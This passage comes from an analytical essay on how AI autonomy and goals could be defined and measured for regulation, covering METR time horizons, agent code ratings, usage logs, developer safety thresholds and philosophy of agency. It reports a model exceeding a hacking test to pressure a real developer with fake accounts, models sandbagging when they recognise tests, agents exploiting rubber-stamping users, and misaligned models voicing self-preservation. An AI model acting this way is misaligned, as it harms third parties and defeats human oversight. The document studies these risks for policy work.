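It is better to grade the autonomy of each action than that of a whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues had already gone part of the way by rating four functions separately. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) instead bases its levels on the authority to carry out a task, break it into parts, start it, and change how people and AI share the work. A rule can go further and skip the overall level. Suppose the overnight agent may read any file, must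 ask before emailing customers, and can't reach the payroll. No single level usefully describes this agent, but a rule can specify whether someone must approve its emails to customers, and the requirement can differ between noon and midnight without causing confusion. A legislator could list the actions that matter, such as moving money or deleting records, and cover any system that can take one of them without approval. Someone would have to write the list and keep it current, and an agent might reach a listed result through unlisted steps.

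Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, still disagree about levels of automation. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the approach he had helped create. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with a critic that the models behind it may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions and observations diverge. A rule for deciding which AI systems need oversight can still use levels, because it only has to sort systems and need not predict how operators will perform. The criticism does weaken a rule that treats every added approval step as added safety, since that is a prediction about operators.

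### Whether autonomy belongs to the model or the deployment

The billing firm's coding assistant shows a confirmation box before each command. When an employee ticks "don't ask again", the system moves from low to high autonomy on the OECD's scale. The model's weights stay the same, and its developer doesn't know about the change.

If autonomy can change while the model stays fixed, it can't be a property of the model alone. Feng and colleagues reach the same conclusion by running one agent at five levels of autonomy and calling the choice of level a design decision. The Defense Science Board similarly refused to treat autonomy as an intrinsic property of vehicles. Bradshaw and colleagues use the term to describe how the machine, the work and the situation interact.

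The model also affects how autonomous a system is. At Feng and colleagues' levels 3 and 4, the agent has to notice when a choice is important enough to raise with the user, and they warn that recognising consequential actions reliably may be difficult. That judgement comes partly from training, and a developer can produce a model that tends to stop and ask or one that tends to continue. The scaffold can undo some of this, for example by replying "yes, go ahead" to every question, but most customers will keep the model's default behaviour. The model's competence matters as well, because people are more likely to turn off confirmation prompts as the model becomes more reliable.

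Autonomy, in the sense of acting without intervention, is therefore a property of the deployment, although the model largely determines how much autonomy people will find worth granting. A legal duty on the model's developer has to take this into account. If the duty began whenever anyone ran the model without requiring approval for its actions, a user's choice of setting would trigger it, and the developer could not know in advance whether the rule applied. Drafters could avoid this by basing the duty on the most autonomous use that is reasonably foreseeable. For a capable general-purpose model, though, that use is nearly always full autonomy, so the test would in effect be a capability criterion, based on what the model can do when left alone.

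It may still be the right one for developers. Feng and colleagues point out that company safety frameworks often ask whether an agent can complete a dangerous task by itself. But an agent that fails alone and succeeds once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click, so a developer should test the model with the approvals granted. The developer can also be held responsible for what it controls: whether the model asks before doing something irreversible, which settings the developer's own products ship with, and how easily a customer can turn the questions off. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can retrain the model and write their own scaffold, so only the duties that apply before release have much force.

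The rest of the burden falls on whoever builds or deploys the agent. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body confirms that an agent with a given set of tools and environment operates at a stated level and no higher. A change to the tools or the environment can invalidate the certificate. If the billing firm gave its agent a new tool for editing the database, the agent's builder would have to apply again, though perhaps by a quicker route. This attaches the duty to each change, but it means a lot of paperwork for firms that change their tools every week.

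Public intuition gives some support to both kinds of duty. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI in their story into a language model and an agentic component, participants judged the agentic component to be more of a cause. When the story included the developer, participants also rated the developer as highly causal and blamed the user less.

### Four awkward cases

A thermostat, a trading algorithm, a coding agent whose owner approves everything without reading it, and a chatbot with no tools are each a hard case for a different part of the definitions.

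| System | Acts without a person | Copes without help | Chooses its own ends | OECD degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | In a narrow range | No | High |
| Trading algorithm | Yes, within set limits | In familiar markets | No | Medium or high |
| Coding agent, approved unread | In practice | Often | No | Low on paper |
| Chatbot that only persuades | Only in sending messages | Varies | Not usually | None |

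Bradshaw and colleagues use the thermostat to show that even a very simple machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. They note that a home thermostat would be no use outdoors in Antarctica. A thermostat gets a top mark for autonomy, but nobody wants to license thermostats, so a rule based on autonomy alone would cover far too many systems. It needs a further condition about what the system can affect or how varied its tasks are. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, for instance, rate autonomy alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

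The trading algorithm's level of autonomy depends on its speed. A trader who sets the strategy and the loss limits, watches a screen and can stop the program is a human on the loop if the program trades slowly enough for the trader to intervene. If it can place thousands of orders before the trader has read the first, the trader can veto only later ones. The same software therefore has medium autonomy with a slow strategy and high autonomy with a fast one. Its ability to cope also varies, since it may do well for years in ordinary markets and badly in a crash. A regulator who checked it on a calm day would learn little about whether people trust it too much.

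A system's official classification can differ from how it works in practice, as the coding agent shows. The agent has to ask before every command, so the OECD's scale puts it in the low category, with a human in the loop. But its owner clicks "approve" two hundred times a day without reading anything, so in practice the agent acts alone. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved design problem, and add that a misaligned agent (one whose aims differ from its user's) could exploit a bored user to gain more freedom step by step. If a definition mentions only approval, the owner can escape the rule by clicking "approve". The definition should require meaningful human involvement, which is review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. Older laws on automated decisions have also had to work out this standard.

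The chatbot is the hardest of the four. Suppose it has no tools, and it tells the billing firm's employee that an old table of customer records is safe to delete. The employee deletes the table. On the OECD's scale, the chatbot has no action autonomy, which seems to match ordinary intuition. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles in their story, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause. Yet the employee had authority and time but not the right information, because the chatbot's information was wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues' scheme describes this better because it separates analysis, which is highly automated here, from action, which is at the lowest level of automation.

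A rule that counts each message as an action would class every customer-service bot that answers without a supervisor as highly autonomous. If messages don't count, the rule would not cover a system that talks thousands of people into something. One compromise is to count messages only when the system is working towards an outcome that the recipient did not ask for, so whether the rule covers a system would depend on its goals as well as its autonomy.

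## How autonomy is measured and the company thresholds built on it

An inspector at the billing firm could learn about the overnight agent by reading the software around the model, testing the model on tasks, or checking records of what the agent has done at work. Researchers have used all three methods to measure autonomy. Task tests measure what a model can do without help, while code and records give evidence of how much independence people have actually given an agent.

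### Inspecting the code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating an agent's autonomy from its code without running it, since running an untested agent costs money and might do harm. The paper defines autonomy as the ability to carry out decisions without human oversight, and divides it into impact (what the agent can do and where) and oversight (how people direct and watch it). It works out the details for AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents from language models.

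| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host machine | Open access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a set end | No set end |
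| Human in the loop (oversight) | Agent always consults the user | Agent consults the user about stopping | Agent never consults the user |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Much of the rating depends on a few settings. AutoGen, for example, has a setting for human input that can be "always", "terminate" or "never". If the billing firm had built its overnight agent in AutoGen, an inspector who found this set to "never" would know that the agent doesn't wait for human input.

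In the pilot, three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications. Eight could run any code, seven had open access to their environment, and seven never consulted the user. All ten kept some kind of log. One application, GPT-Academic, got the highest rating for actions, environment and orchestration but consulted its user at every step. A single overall level would have hidden this difference.

The raters agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.65 for the human in the loop but only 0.30 for actions, partly because raters can easily miss tools that developers add from outside AutoGen. The low agreement on actions is a problem for a regulator, because what an agent can do is probably the most important thing to get right.

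Even a correct reading of the code can give a misleading picture of human oversight. In some of the applications, a search for a human in the loop would have found one sub-agent that consulted a human, even though the sub-agents doing the work consulted no one. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval for every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs approval only after trying several search tools. They have no general answer because it depends on what each action does. The code also can't show whether the person who clicks "approve" has read what they are approving.

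The pilot found that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight. One exception, Composio, consistently switched off the container that shields the host machine. If most developers keep a framework's defaults, a rule about those defaults could affect many agents without anyone inspecting them individually.

### Timing the tasks

The best-known figures on AI autonomy come from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

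METR's researchers first time people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The model then attempts the same tasks without human help. Longer tasks are generally harder, so the success rate falls as the human time rises, and METR fits a curve to the fall:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $H$ is the time horizon, $\beta$ is how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability model. When $t$ equals $H$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half.

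Suppose a model completes 77% of the tasks that take a person one hour, half of those that take four hours, and 23% of those that take sixteen. A curve with $H = 4$ hours and $\beta = 0.6$ fits these results. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than a four-hour task, so the curve gives a success rate of $\sigma(0.6 \times 2) = 0.77$. The billing firm might want an 80% chance of success. Since $\sigma(1.39)$ is about 0.80, the task would have to be $1.39 / 0.6 \approx 2.3$ doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes. The same model therefore has a horizon of four hours at a 50% success rate and 48 minutes at 80%, so a rule based on horizons would have to specify the success rate.

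In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. The original estimate was seven months.

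### How far to trust the hours

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated older models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. The new set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

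With so few long tasks, the estimates for strong models became very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but said not to take the number literally. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. The harder tasks in the November update were meant to help with this.

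In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is awkward for lawmakers because a threshold of, say, 24 hours depends on the horizon itself.

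The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling in human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take humans about thirty minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about two. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

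Whether the horizon carries over to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios suggest that messy work is harder than work with a checkable answer, but they don't show that METR mismeasured anything, because they concern extrapolations. METR found a similar gap when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the results useful, though newer models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year.

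### Looking at records of use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use agents built on the company's models. It drew on full sessions from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and about a million separate tool calls (requests to use a tool, such as running code) from other companies' software.

The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so more capable models probably weren't the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent with more ambitious work.

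People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among newer users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and intervening, though its researchers note that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks that need more input. The records also can't show whether a person who didn't interrupt was paying attention. Anthropic advises against laws that would require approval of every action, which it expects to cause friction without necessarily adding safety, but it sells the product such laws would restrict.

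The other companies' agents give more reason for concern. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop. That figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of a million.

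These records cover one developer's models, and software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Anthropic also can't link a customer's separate calls into a session, or see whether someone reviews the result later. The customer may have this information. A regulator who wanted complete information would therefore need records from both the model's developer and the firm running the agent.

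Outsiders without access to records can still read product documentation, as Staufer and colleagues did for the latest AI Agent Index. They graded agents on Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and found that browser agents mostly worked at levels 4 and 5, while chat assistants stayed between 1 and 3. Business platforms were often at level 1 or 2 while a customer was setting up an agent and between 3 and 5 once it was running. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Because the grades are based on documentation, they are better evidence of what a product allows than of what its customers do with it.

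### A time horizon is a measure of capability

The three ways of using the billing firm's model show what each method can detect.

| Method | Chat window | Coding assistant | Overnight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the model | Same | Same | Same |
| Code inspection | No tools | Can act, but must ask first | Can act without asking |
| Usage records | Employee does the work by hand | Employee approves or refuses each step | Long runs with nobody present |

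A time horizon of 27 hours means that a model completes, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. The model may need far less time, and the figure doesn't mean that it works unsupervised for 27 hours or that anyone would let it. Anthropic made the same point when it compared METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest sessions in Anthropic's own records, which lasted about 42 minutes. METR tests a model with no human interaction and no real-world consequences, while Anthropic's records include the pauses and interruptions of actual use.

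So a threshold on the time horizon is a capability threshold measured in hours. It may be a good one, since it covers general skill at long tasks, but it isn't an alternative to capability thresholds. The billing firm's model would be above the threshold even if the firm kept the approval step on for every command, while a weaker model would be below it even with the database password and no approval step.

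### The thresholds that companies use

The large AI developers commit in their safety frameworks to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Some laws now require them to publish these frameworks. Several frameworks used to have a heading for autonomy, but by 2025 the main thresholds were about automating AI research, for fear that AI could then improve itself too fast for people to keep up.

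| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | Could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capability |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automated AI research, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
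| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Could automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI's 2023 framework had a category called "model autonomy". The April 2025 version replaced it with "AI self-improvement" and moved "long-range autonomy" to a list of research topics that have no thresholds. A model that reaches the lower threshold for AI self-improvement needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the higher threshold also needs them during development.

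Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped that level in 2025 and added one for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the new level when its understanding of its own situation and its ability to act covertly are good enough that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. Models that reach the research thresholds need tighter security, and the September 2025 version also requires a safety review before they are used on a large scale inside the company.

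Anthropic's 2025 policy also had an early checkpoint for models able to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was below that range. Claude Opus 4.5 was within it by the end of the year, and the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 is far above it. A threshold set at a fixed number of hours goes out of date quickly, as the export controls on "high-performance computers" did.

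The lower threshold in that policy required stronger security and a written case that the model's misaligned aims would not cause serious harm. Anthropic practised writing such a case in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of autonomous actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

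When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it added a sabotage threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed action and deception. This threshold comes closest to the criteria Chan and colleagues had in mind, because reliance and access depend on how people deploy the model as well as on what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls the danger an "autonomy threat model" and lists a further update to the threshold for automated AI research.

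### What METR's reviewers found

A developer normally decides for itself whether its model has reached a threshold, so an outside opinion is valuable. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's decisions. Early in 2026, it concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research.

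On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as the August report claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

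The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. They agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which won't last. The claim concerned models as of July 2026, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months the horizon would have more than doubled by the end of November. A low-risk finding made on this basis needs frequent renewal, though it might hold for longer if it depended on good safeguards instead.

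In November METR published a further review, based on much better access to internal data. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but judged it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Even reviewers with extensive data could not say for certain whether the models had crossed the threshold. The public can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

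### When a model recognises the test

As Cohen and colleagues warned, good behaviour in a test proves little if the agent recognised the test. A model that recognises a test can also deliberately do badly, making it seem less capable than it is. Both errors make a model seem to need less oversight than it does. Success is still good evidence of capability, and bad behaviour is still a warning, but a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability.

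A 2026 incident shows how hard a clean record can be to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as was standard for such tests at the time, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

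Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to real work, but if the models recognised the test, the better results are weak evidence of how they would act outside it. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

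A system's ability to detect that it is being tested affects some methods of measuring autonomy more than others. Task tests are affected most, and the company thresholds depend heavily on them. Code inspection avoids the problem because nobody runs the system. Records of ordinary use are affected less than tests, but they are available only after the agent is already in use.

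## What it means for a system to have goals

An inspector can check an agent's settings to see whether it waits for approval, but no setting shows whether it has goals. That depends on how "goal" is defined, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree even about whether a thermostat has one.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The design stance uses what its makers built it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The intentional stance, which most people take when they play against a chess computer, treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it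 will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and across many situations, and that there is nothing more to having them.

Dennett recognised that the intentional stance seems to let us attribute goals to anything. If we treat a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett answered that this prediction is worthless because everyone already knew the lectern wouldn't move. With people, animals and computers, the stance often gives predictions that no other practical method can.

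But then goals seem to depend on how much the observer knows, since an engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to suppose that it wants anything. Dennett replied with a story about Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern, because the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behavior is a matter of fact.

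The overnight agent passes this test. Anyone who knows its instructions can predict that it will try another repair if the first one fails, even without knowing which commands it will use. The same method fails on the backup script, because an observer who assumed that the script wanted to keep the files safe would wrongly expect it to look for another disk when the first was full.

### Comparing two explanations

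Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. An observer starts by giving the two explanations equal odds, then updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability that a weighted mixture of possible agents would behave as the system did, and $M_d$ is the same probability for a mixture of possible devices. A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The part of AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead is a reactive network, but describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while saying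 that it tries to win at Go takes only a few words.

One test of the method used a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent had the goal of reaching one balloon, while the candidate devices reacted only to their last move and the square in front of them. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanation did. When the triangle followed the walls, the device explanation fit much better, even though a person might have said the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

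In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and it still counted as an agent. A definition of this kind can therefore cover Schuett's faulty self-driving car, which can have a goal even though it is bad at reaching it.

The weakness is the list of candidate goals. The researchers knew there were only four possible goals, but nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose language model. The researchers also call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

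### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This excludes a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues objected that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake such a rock for an agent, since the method is based only on what a system actually does.

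The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse standing in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. An observer could not tell a mouse that is after the cheese from one with a fixed habit of turning right, because both would go right. But if the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time and lets the mouse learn this, only the mouse that is after the cheese will switch to the left.

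A thermostat fails this test because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They say the same about most reinforcement learning systems, because the training process adapts but the finished policy is frozen and generally isn't an agent on its own.

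This is awkward for a regulator, who has to deal with the finished product. Also considering how the product was made doesn't help much, because the makers of almost any useful object would have made it differently if it had worked differently.

Language-model agents fit the definition better than most policies whose training has ended. The billing agent's weights are frozen, but if it reads a note in the firm's files that the "refresh" command now erases customer records, and then stops using that command, it has adapted without retraining. A tester could try this on a spare copy of the software.

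Another problem with the formal version of the test is that it requires the researcher to mark some variables in a causal model as "mechanisms". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which proposes a rival score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), objects that nothing determines which variables those are. Whether a situation counts as containing an agent can therefore depend on how the researcher draws the model.

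### Goals inside the system

Some philosophers think a goal must be something inside the system that guides its behavior. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung accepts Dennett's test for a minimal kind of goal-directedness, which even bacteria have, but says the higher kind requires "goal-directed control". A system with this control represents how valuable outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to which outcomes, then combines the two to choose an action. A system under habitual control, by contrast, has only learned which actions tend to work in which situations.

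Psychologists can tell goal-directed action from habit in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, and then see whether the rat keeps pressing. A rat that represents the outcome should stop sooner than one acting from habit.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses how a system learned to judge whether it is an agent. Supervised learning and reinforcement learning both produce systems that respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what the output makes possible later. Butlin therefore counts reinforcement learners, but not supervised learners, as agents. A regulator could use the developer's training records to check how a system learned. But modern language models go through both kinds of training, so a rule based on Butlin's distinction would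 have to specify how much reinforcement learning makes a system an agent.

In *Representation and Agency*, Shea thinks such accounts should also require some unity of purpose. A system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed at the same ends.

All these accounts depend on working out what a system's internal states represent, which researchers dispute. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) asks whether activity inside a language model represents things such as grapefruits and governments, or only words and sentence structure. If researchers can't agree on that, an inspector can hardly certify that a pattern of activity is the goal of correcting the invoices. Different internal goals may also produce the same behaviour. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) want researchers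 to study this possibility. Internal evidence would be most valuable for predicting what a system will do in untested situations.

The choice between theories of belief and desire may matter less than it seems for language-model agents. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories ranging from undemanding to demanding and concludes that such agents can have desires under almost all of them. Other philosophers dispute this, particularly for the demanding theories.

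### The triviality problem

Decision theorists have shown that an agent whose preferences violate certain consistency rules can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. An agent that follows the rules acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Some writers on AI risk took these "coherence arguments" to show that advanced AI would be goal-directed.

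Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates the objection. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function can't be enough to make a system goal-directed.

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some objective. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a function that assigns 1 to every possible history in which it twitches at every step and 0 to every other history. A similar function can be constructed for any other behaviour. A law that covered every system that "maximises an objective" would therefore cover even inanimate objects, such as Dennett's lectern.

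One repair, from the post *Chess bots do not have goals*, is to call a system goal-oriented only if its utility function has a simple description. But the twitching robot's utility function is also simple. The robot still shouldn't be credited with a goal, because "it twitches" predicts just as much and is even simpler. The test therefore has to compare the goal-based explanation with the best mechanical one, as Orseau and colleagues do. Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* makes a similar comparison for a thermostat set to 68 degrees. The switch closes at 66 and opens at 70, and that single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does without mentioning 68 as a goal.

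Even the comparison between device and agent descriptions can become trivial, because a program that describes a device may contain a planner and a goal. The device description therefore never needs to be longer than the agent description by more than the planner's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by also penalising descriptions that take long to compute.

Another repair is to ask whether the goal still predicts behaviour in new situations. "It is trying to win" describes a chess program very well as long as both players make legal moves. The chess post points out that the program doesn't set traps for weaker players, look for more games to win or react when its opponent cheats. Many utility functions predict the same moves as "win" within a legal game but different behaviour outside it.

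A commenter who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, replied that chess programs do pursue goals but are safe because they have so few possible outputs. Both sides agree that the program is harmless, but the reply supports adding a separate condition about how general a system is. That condition would also be easier to check, since an inspector can list what a chess program can do.

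In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) answered Shah differently, arguing that coherence arguments may count against behaviour that they don't rule out. If so, AI systems may tend to become more goal-directed over time. That would be a reason to watch for goals, but it doesn't help an inspector decide whether a particular product has any.

### Goals from a prompt

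An agent running overnight is trying to fix a company's invoices because an employee typed an instruction. Philosophers may ask whether the goal is really the agent's own, but a rule about which systems need oversight shouldn't depend on the answer, because a customer whose records the agent deletes is harmed either way.

Where a goal came from affects who can correct it. The billing firm can read and change its own prompt. A tendency that comes from training is in the weights, so every customer gets it and the developer usually has to fix it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gives examples from models that further training had made misaligned. When asked what goal they would pursue if nobody controlled them, the models gave answers that included world domination and self-preservation. Nothing in the question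 suggested those goals, though answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of what an agent would do.

In practice, an action often depends on both the persona a model is given and the model itself. *ANIMASK* (2026) turned books and scripts into simulated story worlds and gave language models characters to play, each with traits, relationships and goals. The most common ending was a standstill, in which the characters kept their goals but waited and avoided irreversible moves. The paper concludes that the persona fixes who the character is, while the model sets "how far the character will go".

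The finding from fiction may not carry over to office software. If it does, the developer has largely determined whether the agent will erase a table to reach its goal, even though the billing firm chooses that goal. That would be a reason to give the developer and the firm separate duties.

### Goals of a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a simulator that can produce any number of characters. A character can appear to have goals, but in their view the simulator has none. If a chatbot threatens someone to avoid being switched off, it may be playing the rogue AI familiar from science fiction. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the character really has mental states. It attributes them to the character rather than to any one model, because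 several models may together sustain the same character in a conversation.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, which have learned only to predict text. Today's agents have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which on Butlin's account makes a system an agent, so the claim that the model has no goals is weaker when applied to them.

Much of this dispute stops mattering for safety once the system has tools, because an agent that is only playing a part can still erase records if it has the database password. Shanahan and colleagues concede that when role-play has real effects, through email for example, the difference between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot".

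Role-play is still useful for predicting behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have an object in mind. If the player asks it to regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. An agent's goal might be equally unsettled, in which case a single test run would show only one of the things it might try to do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats this kind of stability as the crucial question, and finds the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive.

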